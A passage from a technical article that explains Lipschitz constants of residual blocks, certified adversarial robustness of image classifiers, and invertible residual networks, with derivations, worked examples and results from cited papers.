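# Lipschitz bounds for residual blocks and 1-Lipschitz residual networks

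## Lipschitz constants and certified accuracy

A residual block is a component of deep neural networks that maps its input $x$ to $x + f(x)$, where $f$ is a learned function, usually two or three layers deep. The skip path carries $x$ unchanged, and the branch computes $f(x)$. He and colleagues proposed the design in 2016 to fix vanishing gradients, a problem in which the gradient shrinks towards zero as it passes back through a long stack of ordinary layers to the early ones. The derivative of $x + f(x)$ is the identity plus the derivative of $f$, so a gradient gets through the block even where the derivative of $f$ is close to zero. Transformers and most deep image models now use residual blocks.

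The identity term that helps residual networks train also makes their robustness harder to prove. An attacker can often flip a classifier's prediction by changing an image in ways no person would notice, producing an adversarial example. One defence is to bound how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) note in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* that several groups had proved less robustness for residual networks than for plain convolutional ones on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, although residual networks have higher ordinary accuracy. They attribute the gap partly to the quick bound for a residual block, 1 + Lip(f), which is usually loose.

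### The Lipschitz constant and the product bound

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

The norm here is Euclidean (l2). A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, and a 1-Lipschitz (non-expansive) function never increases the distance between two inputs.

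The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer $Wx + b$ is the largest value of $\|Wv\|/\|v\|$ over all nonzero vectors $v$, because the bias cancels in the difference between two outputs. This is the spectral norm of $W$, written $\|W\|$, and it equals the largest singular value of $W$. A matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has spectral norm 3.

Power iteration is the usual way to compute the spectral norm of a weight matrix $W$. It starts from a random vector $u$, then repeatedly scales $u$ to length 1 and multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$. Each round enlarges the part of $u$ in the direction that $W$ stretches most, relative to the other parts, so $\|Wu\|$ for the rescaled $u$ approaches the spectral norm. During training, one round per step is enough when it starts from the previous step's $u$, which is still nearly right because the weights barely change between steps.

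Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because the norm is the maximum of $\|Wu\|$ over all unit vectors and any particular $u$ can only match or underestimate it. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn that stopping early therefore produces robustness guarantees that are too strong. A valid guarantee requires running the iteration to convergence, adding a correction, or using a method that approaches the norm from above. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived a correction that holds with modest probability for one random start. With 128 starts, the chance that all of them fail drops below one in a trillion.

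The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the individual constants, $\mathrm{Lip}(f \circ g) \le \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)$. Common activations such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, are 1-Lipschitz, so the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, called the product bound, is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a plain feed-forward network.

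The true Lipschitz constant never exceeds the product bound and rarely reaches it. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, together they leave every input unchanged. Their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is above a million. The product bound assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Computing the exact constant would avoid this, but Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) note in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that doing so is NP-hard in general.

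Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose their computed bound was on a small image classifier. In an ordinarily trained model, it was an estimated 39.9 times the true global constant. The real ratio may be smaller, because they could only search for large gradients, which gives a lower bound on the true constant. Replacing the global constant with a local one, valid only near the input in question, would have gained a further factor of just 1.13, so nearly all the slack came from the layer-by-layer multiplication. When they trained the same network with the bound in the loss function, the ratio fell to 1.42. The network had adapted to the bound, which is why almost all later work controls the Lipschitz constant during training instead of estimating it afterwards.

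### From a margin to a guarantee

A classifier outputs one score, or logit, per class and predicts the class with the highest. Let $t$ be the predicted class and let the margin be the gap to the runner-up:

$$M(x) = f_t(x) - \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x)$$

Suppose the network is $L$-Lipschitz and an attacker adds a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$. The vector of logits then moves by some vector $d$ with $\|d\| \le L\varepsilon$. The gap between class $t$ and a rival $i$ shrinks by $d_i - d_t$. With a fixed budget for $\|d\|$, the attacker does best by spending it equally on pushing $t$ down and pushing $i$ up, by $L\varepsilon/\sqrt{2}$ each, which closes the gap by $\sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon$ in total. No perturbation of that size can do more. So if

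$$M(x) > \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon$$

the prediction cannot change anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Turned round, the certified radius is $M(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. Once $L$ is known, the guarantee costs one ordinary run of the network.

To certify a prediction at a radius of 36/255, about 0.141, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. If the best available bound is $L = 40$, the required margin is about 8.

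A large margin does not by itself imply robustness, because doubling all the logits doubles both the margin and the Lipschitz constant and leaves the certified radius unchanged. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a standard 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero about 0.07 away. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

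The factor √2 allows for the worst pair of logits, and a sharper version looks at the actual pair. Write the last layer as $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot g(x) + b_i$, where $g$ is the rest of the network and $w_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$. The gap between two classes is then $(w_t - w_i)\cdot g(x)$ plus a constant, and its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$K_{ti} = \|w_t - w_i\| \cdot \mathrm{Lip}(g)$$

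The certified radius is the smallest value of $(f_t(x) - f_i(x))/K_{ti}$ over all other classes $i$. It is at least as large as the radius from √2 times the product bound, because $\|w_t - w_i\|$ is at most √2 times the spectral norm of the last weight matrix. The two radii are equal when the weight vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. If two of these unit vectors are instead at 60 degrees, their difference has length 1, and the margin required between those two classes for a radius of 36/255 drops from 0.20 to 0.14.

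Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, used this to remove a constraint on the last layer. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks forced the class vectors to stay perpendicular, so an update that turned one vector had to turn the others too, which is a problem with 100 classes. They kept the vectors at unit length but let them point in any direction. On CIFAR-100, one of their networks gained 4.8 points of ordinary accuracy and 4.7 points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

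### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius $\varepsilon$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers $\varepsilon$. Papers also call it verifiable robust accuracy (VRA), certified robust accuracy (CRA) or provable accuracy. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, since an input with no certificate may still resist every attack. The definition requires correct classification because a certificate only shows that a prediction is stable, and a misclassified input can also have one.

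The usual l2 test radii are 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a step each. This is a small perturbation, and certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. Singla and colleagues report that a leading earlier design lost about 30% between 36/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10.

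The guarantees above are deterministic, so they always hold if the bound on $L$ is valid and the arithmetic is sound. The main competitor, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works with any base model, and a clear majority yields a certified radius, but only with high probability. Hu and colleagues put the rate of false guarantees at around 0.1%. Smoothing is also slow. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) reports hundreds of runs of the network per image, and researchers typically test smoothing on only 1% of the validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark. Lipschitz methods need no sampling, which is a large part of their appeal.

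### When a bound of 1 gives too little

Making every layer 1-Lipschitz gives a valid product bound of 1 at any depth. The certified radii can still be very small, because the network can shrink distances.

Suppose each of twenty layers shrinks distances by 10% in the directions that matter for some decision. As the input moves away from the decision boundary, the margin then grows at 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the rate that the certificate allows for, so the certified radius is about eight times too small. If every direction shrank by the same amount, multiplying the output by eight would fix this. Real layers shrink some directions and preserve others, so no single rescaling works. Brau and colleagues describe the best possible certificate as the distance to the decision boundary, which has slope exactly 1 almost everywhere as a function of the input. A score with a smaller slope underestimates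 that distance.

The shrinkage also hurts training, since gradients pass back through the same layers and shrink at each one. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm does not prevent this, because it controls only the largest singular value, and the others can still be small.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proposed building the network from layers that preserve the length of the gradient. For the linear part, this means using orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects its input and leaves every distance unchanged, so it attains the Lipschitz bound of 1 in every direction. They proved that if a network's weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, each matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing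 the function the network computes.

The activations are the harder part. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh belong to the slope-restricted activations, scalar functions $\varphi$ whose slope always lies between 0 and 1:

$$0 \le \frac{\varphi(a) - \varphi(b)}{a - b} \le 1 \quad \text{for all } a \neq b$$

Slope restriction is a stronger property than being 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value, for example, is 1-Lipschitz but not slope-restricted, because its slope is −1 for negative inputs. Analyses that improve on the product bound, such as the semidefinite program LipSDP, use this stronger property. But ReLU has slope 0 for every negative input, so it passes no gradient there. Anil and colleagues showed that a plain network without skip paths must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, its activations are 1-Lipschitz and increasing, and the network has slope 1 almost everywhere.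 Such a network cannot represent even the absolute value. In their experiments, ReLU networks under a tight Lipschitz constraint kept most of their activations positive, which preserved the gradient by giving up the nonlinearity.

Their alternative, GroupSort, splits a layer's activations into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it becomes the MinMax activation (many papers write MaxMin), which outputs the smaller number of each pair followed by the larger. MinMax therefore either leaves a pair unchanged or swaps it. Both operations are orthogonal, so they preserve the gradient's norm, but the activation is still nonlinear because whether it swaps a pair depends on the input.

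MinMax is not slope-restricted, so LipSDP does not apply to it directly. Pauli and colleagues tried rewriting it with ReLU. The larger of $a$ and $b$ is $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and the smaller is $b - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, so each output combines a linear path with a ReLU branch, much like a residual block. The best Lipschitz bound LipSDP could prove for this form was √2, although MinMax's true constant is 1.

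## Why a skip connection gives the bound 1 + Lip(f)

The quick bound for a residual block follows from the triangle inequality: the sum of two vectors is never longer than their two lengths added together. Take two inputs $x$ and $x'$. Let $\Delta x = x - x'$ be the difference between them and $\Delta f = f(x) - f(x')$ the difference between the branch's outputs. The outputs of the whole block then differ by $\Delta x + \Delta f$, and

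$$\|\Delta x + \Delta f\| \;\le\; \|\Delta x\| + \|\Delta f\| \;\le\; (1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f))\,\|\Delta x\|$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality and the second uses the definition of Lip(f). The 1 is the Lipschitz constant of the skip path.

Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derived this for the sum of any two functions, whose constants add, and then set one of the two to the identity. They bounded Lip(f) in turn by the product of the constants of the branch's layers. For a stack of $L$ residual blocks with branch constants $a_1, \dots, a_L$, the product bound becomes

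$$\mathrm{Lip}(\text{stack}) \le (1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)\cdots(1 + a_L)$$

Szegedy and colleagues had already multiplied layer constants in the 2013 paper that first described adversarial examples. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) call that approach scalable but trivial in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. Their semidefinite program, LipSDP, nearly matched the true Lipschitz constant on small digit classifiers, but they wrote it for networks without skip connections.

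The triangle inequality also gives a lower bound:

$$\|\Delta x + \Delta f\| \;\ge\; \|\Delta x\| - \|\Delta f\| \;\ge\; (1 - \mathrm{Lip}(f))\,\|\Delta x\|$$

If Lip(f) is below 1, the block x + f(x) maps different inputs to different outputs, which is the starting point for invertible residual networks. If Lip(f) is above 1, the lower bound 1 − Lip(f) is negative and gives no information, but we can derive another. Since f is the block minus the identity, Lip(f) is at most the block's Lipschitz constant plus 1, so the block's constant is at least Lip(f) − 1.

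Together these put the true constant of a block with branch constant $a$ between $|1 - a|$ and $1 + a$, so the quick bound is too large by a factor of at most $(1 + a)/|1 - a|$. That factor is 1.22 when $a$ is 0.1 or 10, and 3 when $a$ is 0.5 or 2. It grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1, where the branch and the skip path are equally strong. At $a = 1$, the branch $f(x) = -x$ cancels the skip path, so the true constant is 0 while the bound is 2.

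The bound 1 + Lip(f) is finite only when Lip(f) is finite. Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so the bound is infinite for a transformer's attention block. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) collects several bounds that hold when the input stays inside a ball of fixed radius. These bounds grow with the radius and the length of the input sequence.

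### The inner product

In the l2 norm, the squared length of a sum has an exact formula:

$$\|\Delta x + \Delta f\|^2 = \|\Delta x\|^2 + 2\langle \Delta x, \Delta f\rangle + \|\Delta f\|^2$$

The middle term is the inner product of the two differences, which is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when they oppose each other. Its largest possible value is $\|\Delta x\|\,\|\Delta f\|$, and substituting that value turns the right-hand side into $(\|\Delta x\| + \|\Delta f\|)^2$, which gives the triangle inequality again. So the bound 1 + Lip(f) accounts for the length of $\Delta f$ but not its direction.

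Let $s = \|\Delta f\|/\|\Delta x\|$ and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two differences. The block stretches this pair of inputs by

$$\sqrt{1 + 2s\cos\theta + s^2}$$

For $s = 0.5$ this runs from 1.5 at 0 degrees, through 1.118 at 90 degrees, down to 0.5 at 180 degrees. The stretch is at most 1 exactly when $\cos\theta \le -s/2$, or equivalently when

$$\langle \Delta x, \Delta f\rangle \le -\tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta f\|^2$$

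A residual block $x + f(x)$ is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm if and only if $2\langle d, g\rangle + \|g\|^2 \le 0$ for every pair of inputs $x, y$, where $d = x - y$ and $g = f(x) - f(y)$. Whenever $g$ is nonzero, it must therefore point partly against $d$, and the larger the ratio $s = \|g\|/\|d\|$, the closer it must be to the opposite direction. At $s = 0.5$, the angle between $d$ and $g$ must be at least about 104.5 degrees. Most later designs either build this inequality into the branch $f$ or include the inner product when computing the block's Lipschitz constant.

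The bound $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is exact only if, for some input difference $\Delta x$ (or in the limit of a sequence of them), the branch stretches $\Delta x$ by the full factor $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ and $\Delta f$ points in the same direction as $\Delta x$. For a linear branch $f(x) = Wx$, this means that the spectral norm of $W$ is also an eigenvalue of $W$. Symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues always meet this condition, but many other matrices do not.

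### Four branches with the same constant

Four linear branches $f(x) = Wx$, all with Lip(f) = 0.5, show how much a residual block's stretch depends on the direction of the branch's output. The first branch returns half the input. The second makes the block a shear that adds half of the second coordinate to the first. The third rotates the input by 90 degrees and halves it. Its matrix is skew-symmetric ($W^\top = -W$), so $\langle v, Wv\rangle = 0$ for every $v$, and the block stretches every vector by $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$ with $a = 0.5$. The fourth returns minus half the input. In every case, the bound 1 + Lip(f) is 1.5 for one block and $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ for a stack of twelve.

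| Branch | True constant of one block | Product of true constants, 12 blocks | True constant of 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x$ | 1.5 | 130 | 130 |
| Shear by 0.5 | 1.28 | 19.5 | 6.2 |
| Rotation by 90°, halved | 1.118 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| $-0.5x$ | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The bound for the stack of shears is loose for two reasons. Using 1.5 for each block instead of its true constant, 1.28, raises the bound from 19.5 to 130. Multiplying the blocks' constants together adds another factor of three. This is the usual looseness of the product bound, and it remains even when each block's constant is exact.

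Certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 (about 0.141) with a Lipschitz bound of 130 requires a margin of √2 × 130 × 0.141, or about 26, if the layers outside the stack are 1-Lipschitz. The stack of halved rotations has a true Lipschitz constant of 3.8, and using that constant instead reduces the required margin to 0.76.

When expanded, the product $(1 + a_1)\cdots(1 + a_L)$ has one term for each route a signal can take through the network. Each block has a skip path and a branch, so there are $2^L$ routes, and the bound is the sum of their terms. With twelve blocks there are 4,096 routes. If every $a_i = 0.5$ and the routes are grouped by how many branches they pass through, the largest contribution comes from the 495 routes with exactly four branches, which contribute 1/16 each, or about 31 in total. The network attains the bound only if all the routes change the output in the same direction.

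Luo proves a general version of this for networks with arbitrary skip connections, in which the Lipschitz constant is at most the sum over all routes of the product of the constants along each route. For a chain of residual blocks, this sum equals the block-by-block bound, because multiplying out the block-by-block product gives the sum. The thesis describes the block-by-block bound as significantly tighter, but it is tighter only when at least one factor uses a constant smaller than 1 + Lip(f).

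### Scaling the branch

Making the branches smaller lowers the quick bound. To keep it below 2 for twelve equal blocks, each branch constant must be below $2^{1/12} - 1$, or about 0.06. For 36 blocks the limit is about 0.02. A bound of exactly 1 requires Lip(f) = 0, which means the block only adds a fixed vector to its input. The quick bound therefore cannot prove that a useful residual block is 1-Lipschitz, even if it is.

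A gentler version scales each branch by a factor that depends on the depth $L$. If every branch has Lip(f) = 1 before scaling, the quick bound for the stack is as follows.

| Factor on the branch | $L = 12$ | $L = 36$ | Growth with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 69 billion | $2^L$ |
| $1/\sqrt{L}$ | 21 | 257 | roughly $e^{\sqrt{L}}$ |
| $1/L$ | 2.6 | 2.7 | stays below $e \approx 2.72$ |

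If each branch has Lipschitz constant $1/\sqrt{L}$, the bound still grows faster than any power of the depth $L$. At radius 36/255, a margin of 4.2 is enough for 12 blocks, but 36 blocks need a margin of 51. If the constant is $1/L$, the required margin at this radius never exceeds 0.54, but each branch can change an input difference by at most $1/L$ of its length.

The factor $1/\sqrt{L}$ gives a much smaller bound if the branch outputs are perpendicular to their inputs. Each block then stretches a difference by at most $\sqrt{1 + 1/L}$, and the whole stack by less than $\sqrt{e} \approx 1.65$ at any depth. At 36 blocks, the bound is about 257 without this assumption.

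Hu and colleagues multiply the branches of their networks by $1/\sqrt{L}$ and by a learned multiplier for each channel. They borrowed the $1/\sqrt{L}$ factor from work on residual networks without normalization layers because it improved performance. The factor alone does not guarantee a bound, since the learned multipliers can undo it, and they compute each block's constant separately for their certificates.

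### Are the skip path and the branch nearly perpendicular?

Hu and colleagues argue that 1 + Lip(f) should be loose in practice. The bound is tight only if the input that the block stretches the most has the same direction as its output. They consider this unlikely because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly orthogonal.

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In one of the 256-channel networks, a feature map has 16 × 16 × 256 = 65,536 numbers, so a typical cosine is about 0.004. A residual block whose branch has $s = 0.5$ would then stretch a typical difference by a factor of about 1.12.

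A Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all directions, so it can be much larger than the stretch of a random direction. For example, let the residual branch be $f(v) = Wv$, where $W$ is a large matrix with independent Gaussian entries, scaled so that its spectral norm is 0.5. For a random direction $v$, the vector $Wv$ is almost perpendicular to $v$ and about a quarter as long, so the block stretches $v$ by a factor of only about 1.03. But the inner product $\langle v, Wv\rangle$ depends only on the symmetric part of $W$, $(W + W^\top)/2$, whose largest eigenvalue is about $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$ by random matrix theory. When $v$ is the matching unit eigenvector, $\langle v, v + Wv\rangle \approx 1.354$, so $v + Wv$ has length at least about 1.354. Even with random weights, the worst case is therefore much closer to the bound $1 + \mathrm{Lip}(f) = 1.5$ than to the typical stretch of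 1.03.

The shear also shows, in two dimensions, that checking the angle only in the direction the branch stretches most is not enough to find the block's Lipschitz constant. The branch maps that direction to a perpendicular one, so the block stretches it by 1.118. The block's constant is 1.28, reached in a direction between these two, where $\Delta f$ is shorter but makes a smaller angle with the input change.

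Trained weights are not random either. A classifier needs large margins, which it can get by amplifying the input differences that separate the classes. A residual branch does this most efficiently when its output difference points in the same direction as the input difference. The experiment by Tsuzuku and colleagues suggests that training could produce this alignment in residual networks, since including the bound in the loss removed most of the bound's slack. However, they measured the whole layer-by-layer bound and did not isolate the skip connections.

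The argument makes it plausible that the bound is loose, but does not show by how much. Hu and colleagues did not measure the angle or the true Lipschitz constant of a conventional block. They certified fewer images with conventional residual networks than with their proposed design, which fits the argument but could have other causes.

### Measurements on trained networks

The largest measurement of the gap comes from Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. They trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet with no Lipschitz control, and tracked an upper and a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant during training. The upper bound was the product bound, with each residual block counted as 1 plus the bound on its branch. The lower bound was the largest stretch factor at any of 200,000 training images, measured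 as the norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs.

The gap between the product bound and the lower bound reached about 40 orders of magnitude. The product bound was around $10^{27}$ before training started, which would require a margin of about $2 \times 10^{26}$ at radius 36/255. From epoch 60 on, the product bound grew roughly as the seventh power of the number of epochs, while the lower bound grew roughly as the square root.

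A gap between an upper and a lower bound does not show which one is far from the true constant, so Khromov and Singh looked for inputs that would raise the lower bound. For the smaller ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 training images with the largest Jacobian norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. In a two-dimensional toy problem with a small plain network, they could sample the input space densely and estimate the constant almost directly. The estimate was 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and a product bound of 389. These results don't rule out a much larger Jacobian norm at some input far from any image, but with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, the product bound is almost certainly useless here.

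Even a perfect bound would have been too large to give these networks useful certificates. The lower bound on ResNet-18's Lipschitz constant was about 249 on 200,000 images and 262 on 400,000, and the reported errors imply about 279 on the full training set. With a global constant of 279, a certificate at radius 36/255 needs a margin of about 56. An ordinarily trained residual network is that sensitive at some images, so a tighter bound has to be combined with training that keeps the true constant small.

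Skip connections seem to account for little of the 40 orders of magnitude. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so if the initial $10^{27}$ came from them in equal parts, each would contribute a factor of about 49, with 1 from the skip path and 48 from the branch. Dropping the 1 from all 16 blocks would shrink the bound by a factor of only 1.4. Nearly all of the $10^{27}$ comes from the bounds on the branches, each of which is the product of the constants of three convolutions and their normalization layers.

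The gap between the product bound and the lower bound also widens with depth in plain networks. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks with up to five hidden layers of 64 units. From two hidden layers on, the product bound grew roughly as depth to the power 3.3, while the lower bound grew roughly as depth squared. Before training, the lower bound fell as the networks got deeper, and the product bound rose slightly.

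Khromov and Singh also write that a residual block's constant is equal to 1 plus the constant of its branch, although their proof establishes only that it is no larger. The branch $-0.5x$ is a counterexample to the equality. Their upper bound is still valid, but the claimed equality hides how far a single block's true constant lies below 1 + Lip(f), which matters for the designs that follow. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues report a block-by-block comparison of the true constant and the bound in a trained network.

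The 1 from the skip path matters most when the branches have small Lipschitz constants. If training or construction holds each branch's constant near 1, as in networks built for certification, adding 1 roughly doubles the bound at every block. Over twelve blocks, the bound grows by a factor of about 2^12 = 4,096.

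## Invertible residual networks

If the branch f of a residual block has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the lower bound 1 − Lip(f) is positive, so the block never maps two different inputs to the same output. Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018) proved in *Invertible Residual Networks* that such a block also reaches every possible output and therefore has an exact inverse. They also gave a short iteration that computes the inverse.

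Behrmann and colleagues wanted one architecture that could both classify images and model their probability distribution. Their way of modelling the distribution needs an invertible network. Earlier invertible networks, such as Real NVP and Glow, split the input into two parts and transform one part using a function of the other. Behrmann and colleagues' i-ResNet instead keeps ordinary residual blocks and restricts only Lip(f).

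### Running a block backwards

Suppose Lip(f) is at most $c$, with $c < 1$. Inverting the block at an output $y$ means finding an $x$ with $x + f(x) = y$, or equivalently $x = y - f(x)$. The iteration starts from $x_0 = y$ and repeats

$$x_{n+1} = y - f(x_n)$$

Successive iterates satisfy $x_{n+1} - x_n = f(x_{n-1}) - f(x_n)$, so each step is at most $c$ times as long as the one before. The step lengths therefore have a finite sum, and the iterates converge to some point $x^*$. Since $f$ is continuous, $x^* = y - f(x^*)$, so the block maps $x^*$ to $y$. The block is injective, so it maps no other input to $y$. This argument is the Banach fixed-point theorem applied to the map $x \mapsto y - f(x)$. Inverting the blocks in turn, starting with the last, inverts the whole network.

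Adding up the steps that remain after step $n$ gives the convergence rate:

$$\|x^* - x_n\| \le \frac{c^n}{1 - c}\,\|x_1 - x_0\|$$

The branch $f(x) = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on single numbers has Lipschitz constant $c = 0.5$. For $y = 3$, the solution of $x + f(x) = y$ is $x = 2$, because $2 + f(2) = 2 + 1 = 3$.

| Step $n$ | $x_n$ | True error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
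| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 2.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |

In the worst case, the error halves at every step when $c = 0.5$, so reducing it by a factor of 1,000 takes 10 steps. The same reduction takes 66 steps at $c = 0.9$ and 342 steps at $c = 0.98$.

The condition $c < 1$ is sufficient but not necessary for invertibility. The branch $f(x) = 3x$ gives the block $4x$. Dividing by 4 inverts it, but the iteration $x_{k+1} = y - f(x_k)$ diverges. For $y = 4$, it produces 4, −8, 28 and so on, while the correct inverse is 1.

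### Invertible does not mean 1-Lipschitz

The upper and lower bounds from the triangle inequality together confine the block $F(x) = x + f(x)$ from both sides:

$$(1 - c)\,\|\Delta x\| \;\le\; \|\Delta F\| \;\le\; (1 + c)\,\|\Delta x\|$$

Each block is bi-Lipschitz, with a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + c$ and an inverse whose constant is at most $1/(1 - c)$. For $c = 0.9$, these bounds are 1.9 and 10 per block. Over ten blocks, they grow to $1.9^{10} \approx 613$ and $10^{10}$.

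Neither invertibility nor the 1-Lipschitz property implies the other. The branch $0.9x$ gives an invertible block that stretches every distance by a factor of 1.9. The branch $-x$ cancels the skip path, so its block is 1-Lipschitz but not invertible. Invertibility therefore does not make an i-ResNet's certificate any tighter than the quick bound allows. With a forward bound of 613, a prediction needs a margin of about 122 to be certified at radius 36/255, against 0.20 for a 1-Lipschitz network. Dividing each block's output by $1 + c$ would make it 1-Lipschitz, but with a drawback that the next section works out.

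Behrmann and colleagues thought it plausible that i-ResNets would improve adversarial robustness, but they reported no certified accuracy. *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) used i-ResNets to study adversarial attacks, partly because both the network and its inverse have Lipschitz bounds.

An i-ResNet can stretch distances far more than any one of its blocks can, and the forward bound has to allow for this. *LiD-GLM* (2026) proves that any i-ResNet equals the identity plus one function with a finite Lipschitz constant. For $L$ blocks whose branches all have Lipschitz bound $c$, the recursion in that proof bounds this constant by $(1 + c)^L - 1$, which is 612 in the example above. With two blocks, $1.9x$ and $1.9x$ compose to $3.61x$, which a single residual block could only produce with the non-contractive branch $2.61x$.

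### Holding the branch below 1

The branch in these networks contains three convolutions with ELU activations between them. ELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, is 1-Lipschitz, so Lip(f) is at most the product of the three spectral norms. Behrmann and colleagues capped each norm at $k < 1$ (their paper writes $c$), so Lip(f) is at most $k^3$, which is 0.729 for $k = 0.9$.

Behrmann and colleagues enforced the cap by spectral normalization. They estimated the norm of each weight matrix $W$ by power iteration, and if the estimate $\tilde\sigma$ exceeded $k$, they replaced $W$ by $kW/\tilde\sigma$. A convolution acts on the whole image, so its full matrix is much larger than its filter. For convolutions, they ran power iteration with the convolution and its transpose, as Gouk and colleagues had done, because a popular shortcut that uses only the filter weights does not converge to the true norm.

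Power iteration approaches the norm from below, so the rescaled matrix can exceed the cap. If the true norm is 2, the estimate is 1.9 and $k = 0.9$, the rescaled matrix has norm 0.9 × 2/1.9, or about 0.947, which is above the cap but still below 1. The norm stays below 1 as long as the estimate is less than 10% too low at $k = 0.9$, or less than 2% too low at $k = 0.98$. If the estimates are too low by more than this, the branch may no longer be a contraction. The inverse may then not exist, the iteration may diverge, and any forward bound computed from $k$ may be too small.

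After training, Behrmann and colleagues computed the layers' norms exactly, using a singular value decomposition of the Fourier-transformed filters. In their constrained networks, every layer's largest singular value was below 1 and close to the cap $k$. In networks trained without the cap, about two thirds of the layers had a largest singular value well above 1. Spectral normalization with one round of power iteration raised the time for a forward and backward pass on 128 images from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds.

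### The price in accuracy

Behrmann and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without the cap. The table gives their classification errors in percent. The last column gives a bound calculated from the caps by multiplying $1 + k^3$ over the 39 blocks that their appendix describes (the main text gives 54). This calculation leaves out a learned scaling of each channel before every block, which can raise or lower the bound.

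| Cap $k$ per convolution | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Forward bound, 39 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 6.69 | 23.97 | no useful bound |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 6.78 | 24.58 | 1.9 billion |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 6.86 | 24.99 | 10 million |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 6.93 | 25.99 | 99,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 7.72 | 27.30 | 2,050 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 8.71 | 29.45 | 99 |

Enforcing invertibility with $k = 0.9$ raises the error by only 0.09 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. A standard ResNet-164 of similar size had errors of 5.50% and 24.30%, so part of the gap between it and the invertible network on CIFAR-10 comes from other changes to the architecture. At $k = 0.5$ the error increases by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 on CIFAR-100, and the forward bound is still about 99. A certificate at radius 36/255 would then need a margin of about 20. Reducing $k$ further would lower the bound, but the errors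 were already rising quickly.

To test the inverse, they reconstructed images from the network's final features, with 100 iterations per block. The constrained networks recovered the images, and 5 to 20 iterations were enough to make the errors imperceptible. This agrees with the theory, by which a branch with Lipschitz constant 0.729 needs at most 22 iterations to reduce the error by a factor of 1,000. Reconstruction with the unconstrained network failed on CIFAR-10 but succeeded on MNIST, so a residual network can be invertible without the constraint.

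The residual design also classified better than the older invertible designs. Glow had an error of about 12.5% when retrained as a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 8.03% for an i-ResNet that matched Glow's depth and width as closely as possible.

### Modelling a distribution

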